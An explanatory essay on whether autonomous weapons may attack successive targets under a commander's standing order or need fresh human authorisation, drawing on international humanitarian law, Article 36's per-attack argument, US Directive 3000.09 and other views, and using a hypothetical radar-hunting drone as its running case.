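# Human control over autonomous weapons across successive attacks: standing orders and fresh authorisation

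## What the question is: attacks, orders and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Some destroy themselves in their first strike. Others carry many missiles or rounds and may be able to find and attack another target afterwards. The question is whether they should be permitted to do so without a new human order. The answer depends on what could justify forbidding it, and on whether an order that a commander gave once, perhaps hours earlier, can provide the human control that most governments say they want.

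Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none covers autonomous weapons. The convention's review conference of November 2026 gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported, and left open whether the instrument will be binding. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Much of the argument is about what that law already requires of the person who sends out an autonomous weapon.

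### What makes a weapon autonomous

The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous under the draft if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Someone always sets them, because the weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a target profile, the sensor pattern that it treats as a target, and a person has to decide what goes into that profile. For a radar, the profile might be the frequency and rhythm of the radar's pulses.

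The user of an autonomous weapon neither knows nor chooses exactly what it will hit, or when or where, because its surroundings trigger it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats this as a core problem.

Armed forces already use weapons like this. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), they use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a human supervisor. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes two that are useful to have in mind. Phalanx is a gun that many navies mount on their ships against incoming aircraft and missiles. It searches, tracks, fires and checks whether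 it has destroyed the target, all by itself, and if a second missile is on its way it can turn to that one. Harpy, from the manufacturer Israel Aerospace Industries, is a missile that patrols from the air, detects enemy radars and destroys them. The last human decision, Saxon points out, is to launch it; nobody picks the radar. (The manufacturer told Saxon that a human always takes part in acquiring the target. That is hard to square with its own publicity, in which Harpy loiters for many hours and attacks radars autonomously.)

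The question of a second attack arises for an aircraft that carries missiles, but not for a single Harpy, which is destroyed when it strikes its first radar.

### Twelve missiles and a second radar

Suppose a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft with 12 small guided missiles over a 20 km by 20 km area for six hours, with an order to strike air-defence radars of a stated type. The aircraft finds and destroys one radar, and later detects a second one 15 km away.

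This case is easy in one respect, because the target is a military radar. IHL distinguishes things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from things that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A military radar is much less likely to change its status in that way, so the weapon is less likely to hit something the law protects. But the area covers 400 square kilometres, and for any given spot in it the commander may not know whether a family has stopped its car beside the radar, or whether the operation that the radar threatened is still going ahead.

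What must happen before the aircraft may fire again depends on the arrangement that she chose.

She may have required that a person approve each attack. The aircraft then reports the second radar and holds its fire until someone approves the attack. This approval is a *fresh authorisation*, a new human order, given after one attack, that permits the next. If the radio link fails, or the person who should answer is busy, the radar survives. People in the field say that such a system has a human "in the loop". Strictly speaking, the aircraft is not operating as an autonomous weapon in this mode, though its hardware can be the same. The United States defence department's 2012 directive, which Saxon quotes, calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected.

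She may instead have chosen *supervision*, which puts a person "on the loop" with the power to stop the aircraft but no duty to approve what it does. The aircraft now turns towards the second radar on its own, and the supervisor has until it fires to call it off. An aircraft flying at 150 km/h would take six minutes to cover the 15 km, and would fire sooner if its missiles have any range. If the supervisor does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas it would not if a person had to approve it.

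Or she gave one order and left the aircraft to carry on. It checks that the signal matches the profile, that the radar is inside the area and that the six hours have not run out, then fires. No one needs to be watching or even have a working link to it. Armed forces want weapons that can work without a link partly because an enemy with air-defence radars probably has jammers too.

An order of this last sort is a *standing order*. A person gives it once, and it permits a class of future attacks whenever stated conditions hold, until it lapses or someone withdraws it. Supervision usually rests on a standing order as well. Someone specified in advance what the aircraft may strike, and the supervisor can veto an attack.

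A standing order can also contain points of *renewal*, at which it lapses unless a person confirms it. The commander might set one every two hours or after every three engagements. Renewal differs from fresh authorisation because it depends on the time elapsed or the number of engagements, not on which target comes next. With renewal every two hours, the weapon attacks a second radar that appears after 70 minutes without anyone approving that attack. If nobody has confirmed the order by the two-hour mark, the weapon cannot attack a radar that appears five minutes later until someone does.

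### What the law means by an attack

So far "attack" has meant whatever the aircraft does to one radar, but the term also has a legal definition. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary whether in offence or defence". A ship that shoots down an incoming aircraft to defend itself is therefore also attacking under Article 49, and the rules on attacks apply to it.

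An attack can include more than one *engagement*, which is a single application of force by a weapon to a target. If the aircraft needed two missiles for the first radar, one for the antenna and one for the crew cabin, that would be two engagements but, on almost any reading, one attack. Both sides of the wider debate accept this distinction. Article 36 (2015), a British organisation that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons and is named after a different article of the same protocol, told governments that one attack may include several uses of force, as long as the attack is limited in time and space. The United States said in 2019 that a single firing might be only one part of an attack, as quoted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021).

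Article 49 does not define when an attack begins or ends. On some readings, the whole six-hour flight would be one attack, so striking the second radar would not start a new one. For now, this section treats the strikes on the two radars as separate attacks.

How attacks are counted matters because the main duties of IHL apply to attacks. *Distinction* requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* require those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

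These duties fall on people. According to the experts' draft, IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. The aircraft therefore has no duty to assess proportionality. If striking the second radar is a second attack, a person must have met the duties for that attack too, and the open question is when they may have done so.

### A judgement and an order

The rule at the centre of the dispute comes from a background paper that Richard Moyes wrote for a meeting of CCW states. In it, the organisation Article 36 (2016) argues that a weapon may not move on to a further attack "without human legal judgment being applied in each case", and that people must have the means to act on that judgement in time, through some form of control system. We call this the *per-attack condition*. It is part of a larger idea, *meaningful human control*, a phrase Article 36 coined for human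 control substantial enough to count legally and morally.

The per-attack condition requires a human to apply legal judgement to each attack. It does not require a new order before each one, though readers often think it does. For example, the commander might have photographs of both radars before take-off. She could study each site, look for houses nearby, assess the military advantage of destroying each radar, and conclude that she could lawfully strike both. The aircraft would then destroy the first radar and fly on to the second without a new order, but she would already have applied legal judgement to each attack.

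Fresh authorisation and the per-attack condition differ in timing. Fresh authorisation requires a human act between the first attack and the second. The per-attack condition requires a judgement about the second attack, but its wording allows that judgement to be made at any time before that attack. A person who gives a considered order between the attacks meets both requirements. A person who did all the considering before the first attack meets only the weaker per-attack condition, provided that she also kept some way of acting on her judgement if it changed.

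A supervisor who sees the second radar on a screen, looks at what stands around it and leaves the aircraft alone has also made a new judgement, without giving a new order. Conversely, someone at headquarters could radio "carry on" after the first strike, before the aircraft has found anything else, and that would be a new order with no new knowledge behind it. The organisation Article 36 would not accept that a person exercises control by pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on. So a new order is the stronger requirement only if somebody has thought about the order.

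The case as first described is harder, because the commander has no photographs and has never heard of the second radar. Before take-off, she could only make a judgement about a class of targets, namely any radar of this type inside this square within these six hours. Does a judgement about a class count as a judgement about each attack that falls under it? Article 36's paper suggests that it does not, since it refers to a human assessing a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. But a commander who knows the area well, and has good reason to think that no civilians will enter it before the evening, has surely judged something about the second radar, even if she could not have said where it was.

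### Four answers

Four views compete over what the aircraft may do now.

One view, represented by Article 36, is that every attack needs its own human judgement about that objective in the circumstances at the time. Another is that one human decision can cover many attacks, as long as the person who made it could foresee that their effects would stay within the law. A third is that a standing order is itself a form of human control, because the weapon is carrying out what a person decided and told it to do. The last is that standing orders are acceptable only within set limits, such as those in the GGE on LAWS draft on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements that a weapon may undertake by itself.

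## The view that every attack needs a new human judgement

In a 2011 doctrine note, Britain's Ministry of Defence described a case much like the aircraft with 12 missiles. An uncrewed aircraft searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds, and a person decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval. The ministry considered this entirely legal, provided that the control system had properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles.

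The ministry had treated proportionality as a difficult problem that artificial intelligence might solve in less than 15 years. Article 36 called this naive in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that proportionality has no such solution because nobody can say exactly how much civilian harm a military advantage justifies, so someone has to make a moral judgement. Article 36 also thought it was not enough for a person to set the parameters of the weapon's mission. It wanted a person to start the attack by a positive act, knowing what was around the target and why the system had suggested it. It said control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out several attacks that needed specific, timely thought about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects.

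When CCW states first met to discuss autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly backed a requirement for human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. In its paper for that meeting, Article 36 (2014) explained that it focused on individual attacks because that is the level at which commanders have to make their legal judgements. Richard Moyes developed this remark into an argument two years later.

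### The argument from the structure of the law

Moyes's argument is in the Article 36 paper that contains the per-attack condition, and he builds it on the text of Additional Protocol I. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules on attacks bind people. Machines do not apply legal rules.
2. Those rules impose their duties attack by attack.
3. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time.
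4. The people who plan or decide on an attack must be able to suspend or cancel it.
5. Therefore a person must make a legal judgement about each attack, and must have the means to act on that judgement in time.

The four premises are legal claims, and the treaty supports them fairly well. The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people. An attack is indiscriminate unless the attacker directs it at a specific military objective, so someone must have identified one. An object is a military objective only if destroying it would bring a military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

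On this view, machines do not apply legal rules. Suppose a weapon is programmed to fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles. According to Moyes, when it fires it is carrying out a process, not applying the rule of distinction. The commander took that process into account when she judged that the planned attack would be lawful. The argument therefore does not depend on how good the technology is, and even a weapon that never mistook a bus for a tank would need a person to judge each attack.

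One objection is that programmers could make the judgement by building the right responses into the weapon. Moyes answers that this would give up human legal agency and break with the case-by-case approach of the rules. The defence ministry could reply that its software does assess each case. A moral argument is then needed to support the legal one. Article 36 had argued in *Killer Robots* that complying with the law has value only if one is free to do otherwise, and that the rules of war draw their force from people who repeatedly choose to comply. A machine that cannot choose otherwise does not comply in this sense, however well it behaves. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks the rules exist simply to protect civilians.

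Moyes grants that a single attack may strike several objects, and he says he is not deriving a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons directly from existing law. *Killer Robots* had already acknowledged that no existing rule explicitly requires human control over every attack, which is partly why Article 36 wanted states to write one.

### A judgement or a new order?

Moyes's premises do not establish that the aircraft needs a new order before it attacks the second radar. The phrase "at the time" means that the radar must be worth destroying when the missile arrives, whatever was true when the commander gave her order. It does not require her to make that judgement at that moment. She may predict beforehand whether the radar will be worth destroying, as anyone does who fires a missile with a long flight. The rule on proportionality also concerns predictions, since it refers to the harm an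 attacker expects and the advantage she anticipates.

Article 36 accepts predictions of this kind in its own examples. A sensor-fuzed weapon searches an area of ground for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strikes the first object that matches. The commander chooses the area but has no control after launch over what the weapon hits. Article 36 worried that a tractor or a school bus might match too. Still, it held that a commander should know enough to predict the effects and apply the law if the area is small and fixed and the time is short.

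This leaves Article 36 with an awkward choice about what a legal judgement must cover. If it must be about a particular object that the commander has in mind, the sensor-fuzed weapon fails the test on its first strike, because she does not know which vehicle it will hit. If a judgement about whatever turns up in a small, well-known area is enough, it is hard to see why one judgement could not cover two attacks there. On this second reading, whether a judgement is good enough depends on how much the commander knows about the place and the period, and the number of attacks matters only because a weapon that makes many of them usually needs more room and more time. The commander who sent her aircraft over 400 square kilometres without photographs may well have known too little, but in that case she also knew too little about the first radar.

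Moyes comes close to this reading himself. He imagines a weapon that strikes the vehicles of an armoured group one by one. A legal assessment of the whole may be reasonable if the group sits in a fairly bounded area that the commander knows about. As the group spreads out, she understands less of what surrounds each vehicle, and at some point such an assessment becomes unreasonable. Moyes says the law alone does not determine where that point is.

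Because a commander has a duty to call off an unlawful attack, she also ought to be able to stop the aircraft. If she learns at the fourth hour that refugees are camping beside the radar sites, she needs a working link or some other way to recall it. But a supervisor can have the power to stop an attack without the aircraft having to wait for permission to begin one. Moyes writes that people should be able to cancel or suspend an attack, and that a weapon which operates for longer may need some means of timely intervention, such as a way to stop it, but neither is a duty to approve the next attack.

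*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Moyes from the same month, makes a stronger demand. It holds that a weapon may not go from one attack to another unless each attack has undergone human legal judgement and a human has also ordered the weapon to proceed.

Roff and Moyes defend the demand for an order by appealing to levels of command. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level, where units fight particular actions, from the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns, and the strategic level, where leaders direct the war as a whole. The duties of precaution apply to attacks, which Roff and Moyes place at the tactical level. So a general who orders the destruction of the enemy's air defences does not, by that order alone, control the strike on any one radar. That seems right, and it rules out one kind of standing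 order, the sweeping kind issued by headquarters.

Even the stronger wording does not rule out a tactical commander ordering an aircraft, before take-off, to destroy one radar and then another. The commander has then judged both attacks and ordered the aircraft to go from one to the next, so the wording leaves open when the order must come. The rest of the paper does not require the order to come between attacks either. In their general account of control, Roff and Moyes say that "timely" action may mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context, and that another system or process may intervene instead of a human. Israel's delegation argued at the 2026 Geneva talks, according to a United Nations transcript, that once personnel have determined the specific target or targets, a human has already made the critical judgement.

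### How an attack could grow

Article 36's second argument is that, unless people insist on judging each attack, growing autonomy might expand the legal notion of an attack. The argument began as a concern about technology in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), which warned that, as sensors and programming improved, or were claimed to, armed forces would let weapons operate on their own over ever wider areas for longer periods. Article 36 made the legal argument in its remarks to the CCW meeting of April 2015. It said that users have less control over a weapon's effects when the weapon runs for longer, covers more ground, uses a looser description of its targets, or operates where more people and objects match that description. It therefore argued that an attack must be small enough, in time and space, for a commander to gather and assess the information she needs.

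Moyes explained the following year why it would be dangerous to count a whole operation as one "attack". The legal tests apply to each attack, so a commander would apply them only once, to the operation's total harm and total advantage. She could then approve an operation containing individual actions that would be unlawful by themselves.

Suppose that the aircraft is going to strike six radars. Five stand on empty hillsides. The sixth, an old one that hardly matters, stands beside a block of flats, and striking it would probably kill eight civilians. As an attack in its own right, the sixth strike looks plainly excessive. But if the six-hour flight is one attack, the commander weighs eight deaths against the loss of six radars, and she may well find the price acceptable. Nobody has changed a word of the rule on proportionality, and she has applied it. The people in the flats are worse protected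 all the same. (She must still take precautions, and if she knows about the flats she ought to leave the sixth radar out. Over a wide area she is less likely to know.)

Moyes adds that governments could not rely on their own weapons reviews to catch this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The reviewer has to ask whether forces can use the weapon in attacks that meet the legal tests. If the weapon has already loosened everyone's idea of what an attack is, the reviewer will apply the looser idea and approve the weapon.

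Moyes is forecasting how governments will come to read the word "attack", and he names no government that has read it this way. But the per-attack condition itself gives some reason to take the forecast seriously. A state that accepted the condition but wanted its aircraft to carry on after the first radar could comply by calling the entire flight one attack, and the condition would then forbid nothing. Roff and Moyes recognise this loophole. They concede that the law does not define the limits of an attack in practical terms, and they note that autonomous weapons may be able to strike widely scattered objects that belong to one class of target.

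The argument from the structure of the law therefore depends on the argument from erosion. A duty to judge each attack will achieve little if what counts as "an attack" can keep expanding, so how attacks are counted matters to Article 36's case. But the remedy for this expansion is to limit how long an attack may last and how far it may extend, which is different from requiring a new order between attacks. In its comments on the experts' draft, Article 36 (2025) listed limits on the types of targets, duration, area and scale among the core elements of effective rules on meaningful control, alongside informed moral and legal assessments.

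### The moral case for a decision on each killing

The legal argument applies equally to a strike on an unstaffed radar and to one that kills a radar's crew. Article 36 also wants people to reason morally about each attack, and others who share this view argue specifically about killing.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), argue that humans should decide whether to use force because they have reason and "prudential judgment", meaning the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. This is a good reason to want a human decision somewhere, but the commander used her reason and experience when she gave the standing order, and she could say that she applied them to a particular situation, namely this area on this day. Christof Heyns, then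 the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more definite in a speech that Article 36 quotes. He wanted humans to keep meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack, though he allowed that they might do so from a "wider loop".

Maya Brehm's 2019 paper for Article 36 addresses the problem with standing orders more directly. One concern she describes is that the link between what a person intends and what happens to the victim weakens when nobody considers the victim in real time and a process fixed beforehand has simply allowed for the death. This fairly describes how a standing order works. Brehm also points out that those who decide on an attack may choose to spare even a lawful target. Binding the decision in advance in an algorithm gives up that discretion, which she regards as unacceptable.

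Brehm concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people. She thinks many of the same objections apply to weapons that target objects, but that their use may be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined. The aircraft is hard to classify because it searches for radars but will also kill whoever is operating them.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) also centres on the discretion to hold fire. Shany and Shereshevsky begin with a difficulty for their own side. If programmers enable a weapon to carry out a lawful attack on a legitimate target, how does a soldier's decision to fire differ morally from the decision of the people who programmed the weapon and sent it out? They prefer to rest their case on choice itself rather than on the common answer that soldiers can feel compassion, because soldiers can also feel anger and cruelty.

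Shany and Shereshevsky's best example is from George Orwell, who once saw an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. The laws of war would have allowed him to, but they never oblige anyone to use force against a legitimate target. Shany and Shereshevsky think that this kind of restraint, beyond what the law requires, is a large part of what keeps war humane. When a commander orders soldiers to shoot the enemy on sight, a soldier can still hold fire, as Orwell did. When a commander gives the same order to an autonomous weapon, it strikes whatever matches the profile, with no soldier in a position to decide against it.

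Shany and Shereshevsky count a weapon as under meaningful human control if an operator can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, by either approving or vetoing the strike. A supervisor who watches the aircraft turn towards the second radar and can veto the strike therefore meets their test without giving a new order. The commander who studied photographs of both sites before take-off and then lost contact with her aircraft does not. She made a legal judgement about each attack, as Moyes requires, but nobody could decide to spare the crew once she had sent the aircraft off.

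However, this is equally true of the crew of the first radar. An unsupervised Harpy makes only one attack, but it also leaves no chance for anyone to change their mind. The argument from choice is an objection to all killing by unsupervised weapons, so it gives no special reason to stop a weapon after its first strike. It also sets a low standard for how people use their choice. Shany and Shereshevsky say of AI systems that recommend targets to soldiers that the formal ability to refuse is what counts, even if soldiers tend to defer to the machine. Article 36 could not accept this, since it does not regard approval without understanding as control.

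The two camps also disagree about the law. Shany and Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions without direct human control, and they find it difficult to say that IHL currently prohibits such weapons. Moyes would reject the assumption because he thinks that only people can apply those rules. Shany and Shereshevsky look instead to human rights law, especially the right to life. In 2019, when Shany was a member, the United Nations Human Rights Committee wrote that autonomous weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about that right, but it did not answer them.

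Shany and Shereshevsky do not claim that human choice must always take priority. Engineers might one day build weapons that imitate human restraint and sometimes hold fire even when shooting would be legal, although there are few signs that states plan to. And if autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the suffering in war, that might outweigh the loss of human choice, but Shany and Shereshevsky would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapons. A government that proved this would have answered their objection but not Moyes's, because his argument does not depend on how well the weapon performs.

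## The view that one human decision can cover many attacks

The opposing view starts from Moyes's first premise, that the law of war binds people and not machines. On this view, by sending out the aircraft, the commander decided on every attack it would make. Each attack must still be lawful, but one decision can cover them all if she knew enough when she made it.

### Who decides that the weapon will fire

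The legal scholar Tim McFarland made this case in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which publishes contributors' own views. He starts from the fact that an autonomous weapon contains a computer running software that people wrote. That software determines when the weapon begins an attack and how it reacts if its surroundings change. Unless the weapon malfunctions, everything it does follows from a process that people defined. McFarland infers that operators exercise control through the weapon's control system rather than losing control to the weapon, whether or not anyone can watch or intervene while the system runs.

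Whether a commander chooses a crewed bomber or the autonomous aircraft, the decision to attack is therefore a human one. With the bomber, someone decides during the attack, while the aircraft executes a decision process that people specified earlier. By activating the aircraft, the commander decides to carry out "one or more individual attacks" through that process, or at least accepts that an attack may result. According to McFarland, autonomy changes the character of the commander's decision. The commander may still pick each target, or may make a broader, "policy-like" decision that the software applies to each target.

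Moyes also thinks that a weapon which fires at a heat pattern is only carrying out a process. He concludes that a person must still judge whether the attack is lawful, whereas McFarland concludes that a person has already decided to attack. Both can be right, because a person can make that decision without judging whether it is lawful. An officer who orders her gunners to shell a village she knows nothing about has still decided to shell it. McFarland's argument answers the complaint that no human decided to strike the second radar, but it does not show that anyone knew enough to strike it lawfully.

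In the same post, McFarland writes that attackers may sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, but that other cases may require a good deal of direct human involvement. He treats the moral objections separately. He suggests that if people find the arguments about dignity or public conscience persuasive, states could require some human involvement for its own sake, without calling it control. Brehm's objection to binding a decision in advance would then still stand, but as a separate demand.

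The argument is weaker where it treats the programmers and the commander as one group. The programmers defined the process and the commander activated it, so her decision covers the attacks that follow only if she understands what their software will do. A reader of the post raised this problem for weapons that learn, asking how the people who wrote the software could still control what it learned later. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn and verify that any learned behaviour stayed within the law. He left open whether a weapon would need a new legal review each time it learned something significant. This problem matters little for an aircraft with a fixed radar profile, but it would matter for one that revised its profile after each strike.

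### What the law requires of the decision

The other part of the case is that IHL regulates how people use a weapon but sets no timetable for their decisions. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) replies to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the United States Naval War College but wrote in their own names, accept that existing law would forbid some conceivable autonomous weapons outright. They argue that the use of others would be unlawful only if it broke the rules on the conduct of hostilities. No such weapon operates entirely without human involvement, since someone has to program it to work within set parameters and an operator has to decide to employ it in a particular battlespace.

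If lawfulness depends on how a weapon is used, it depends on the rules on use, which contain little about timing. Proportionality concerns expected harm and advantage, so the attacker's decision is judged by what she knew and could foresee. It does not specify how long before the explosion she must decide. The rule on precautions requires whatever is feasible. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 journal article, finds that IHL does not explicitly require any specific type or degree of human intervention in a weapon's operation. He adds that armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer in flight, and leave mines on land and at sea for long periods without direct supervision.

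Mines are the best precedent for this view, though they also give its critics an argument. Whoever lays a minefield decides once, and the mines may then destroy several vehicles over several months without anyone approving each explosion. Defenders of the view can therefore argue that the law has long let one decision cover many uses of force. But many governments thought mines needed more than the general rules, so they wrote a separate protocol to the CCW and, in 1997, a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States declined to join. Critics can argue from this that states tried letting one decision cover many uses of force and then felt the need to restrict it.

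Schmitt and Thurnher also explain why armed forces will want weapons that can keep operating without human operators. They cite an estimate that it takes at least 55 people to operate a single Predator drone. Jamming is another danger, and combat may become too fast for operators to follow. These military reasons do not make anything lawful by themselves, but they matter to the law indirectly, because a precaution that nobody could take in the circumstances is not feasible.

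### Directive 3000.09

The United States has adopted a version of this view as policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. It governs the department's own weapons but exempts mines. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, comments on the new text clause by clause in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

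The central clause requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about how they use force. The wording has not changed since 2012, and it does not state when or how often a person must exercise this judgement. According to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "appropriate" has no formal or agreed definition. American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the surroundings.

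Another clause requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions, and within any other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the 2023 version added the area. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

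For the aircraft with 12 missiles, the commander intends attacks only within the 20 km square and the six hours. If a second radar appears inside the square after 70 minutes, this clause does not require human input before the aircraft fires. If that radar is mounted on a lorry and leaves the square as the aircraft approaches, the aircraft must break off the attack or seek human input. The directive provides for something close to fresh authorisation when the weapon cannot stay within its bounds, but not each time it completes an attack.

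The clause sets no maximum, since the commander's intentions determine the bounds. Scharre also notes that the old directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons behaved as described, and that "sufficient confidence" is a weaker requirement. A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The legal duty therefore falls on the officer who approves the mission as well as on anyone monitoring the weapons.

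The special approvals that the directive requires are for weapons, not individual attacks. Three senior officials must agree before formal development of certain autonomous weapons begins, and senior officials must agree again before the weapons enter service. They must repeat the review if changes to a weapon's software, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside what they approved. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming objects are exempt. An aircraft that hunts radars without supervision would have to pass both reviews, but after that it would not need those officials' permission to attack a particular radar.

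Even with semi-autonomous weapons, one human selection can cover several engagements. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon may then engage the tanks in it. Just Security describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the article suggests that this would arguably break the chain of human judgement. Moyes had a similar worry about an armoured group that spreads out. A state that does without the per-attack condition still has to define when the target group its officer approved no longer exists.

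### Why nobody has to approve each strike

According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it. American officials often speak as if it required a human in the loop, which Horowitz calls a myth. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he explains that the drafters left that phrase out on purpose.

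Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target where there is no radio contact. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. It then searches for a target, and nobody can override it. Horowitz sees human judgement in both the commander's decision and the operator's, as with today's radar-guided missiles, and he sees the more capable seeker as the only difference.

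His next example is closer to the aircraft with 12 missiles. An uncrewed combat aircraft enters an active war zone with orders to attack enemy bombers, and launches missiles at them as it identifies them. The commander who authorised the mission has supplied the human judgement and remains responsible for the use of force. No one separately approves the later attacks. Horowitz would allow this only if testing had shown that the aircraft's software could accurately target the bombers.

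Horowitz calls this a harder case than the missile, but it is easy in one respect, because an enemy bomber is military by nature and has no houses near it in flight. He expects that an autonomous tank would need far more human oversight and a narrower mission, because it would meet more varied targets and circumstances. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on "cleaner" battlefields. So even for Horowitz, how much a single decision can cover depends on where the weapon is going. A radar somewhere in 400 square kilometres of countryside is a harder target than a bomber, but a much easier one than a man with a rifle in a city.

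Horowitz says that the United States opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many guided weapons lack, let alone unguided ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants constant supervision, but a weaker one to Article 36, which accepts sensor-fuzed weapons if the commander knows enough about the area. Horowitz also says that the commander's decision must be informed, but he does not say how much she must know about the third bomber. Her accountability for the attack does not settle this, since a commander can be accountable for a decision made in ignorance.

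### The revision ordered in 2026

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, to issue an update within 90 days and review it every year. EPIC, an American privacy group, dates the memorandum to 5 June in its notice *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which puts the deadline at 3 September. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

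It is hard to predict what the update will do about successive attacks. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. But the White House also wants AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. If the new directive applied that standard to every mission, an aircraft out of contact for six hours would have trouble meeting it. The definition may equally be a general aim that the department will meet through testing.

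In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which it did not publish but Bloomberg obtained, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and foresees systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions, the kind of statement Horowitz had complained about a year earlier. For now, the aircraft with 12 missiles remains hypothetical for the United States. Just Security knew of no reports that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

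### The second radar

On this view, the aircraft may strike the second radar without a new order, provided that the commander's decision before take-off was sound for any radar it might find. She needed good reason to expect that whatever matched the profile in the area would be an enemy radar, and that the civilian harm at any site would not be excessive. She also needed to expect that destroying a second radar would still bring a military advantage once the first was gone. If the loss of one radar opens the gap that her bombers need, the second may be worth much less. If her decision met these conditions, it does not matter that she did not know about the second radar, since she did not know about the first one either.

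Even if one human decision can cover many attacks, attackers must still do everything feasible to choose means and methods that minimise the expected harm to civilians. If the radio link works and an officer is free to look at pictures from the aircraft, a brief look at each site before the aircraft fires is feasible and might save lives, so the commander may be legally obliged to arrange it. The general law would then require something very like fresh authorisation, although no rule mentions it. If the enemy is jamming the link, the same law may allow the aircraft to continue attacking without these checks.

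McFarland adds the condition that the people responsible for an attack must keep the practical ability to meet their duties. They need enough information about the attack and the weapon's behaviour, and enough power to change that behaviour as circumstances change. He suggests treating this as risk management, in which the commander watches for developments that would make an unlawful attack unacceptably likely and responds to them. If she expects to lose contact with the weapon, she can choose a shorter flight or an emptier area, so that less is likely to change while she cannot intervene.

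### What stops one decision from covering a month?

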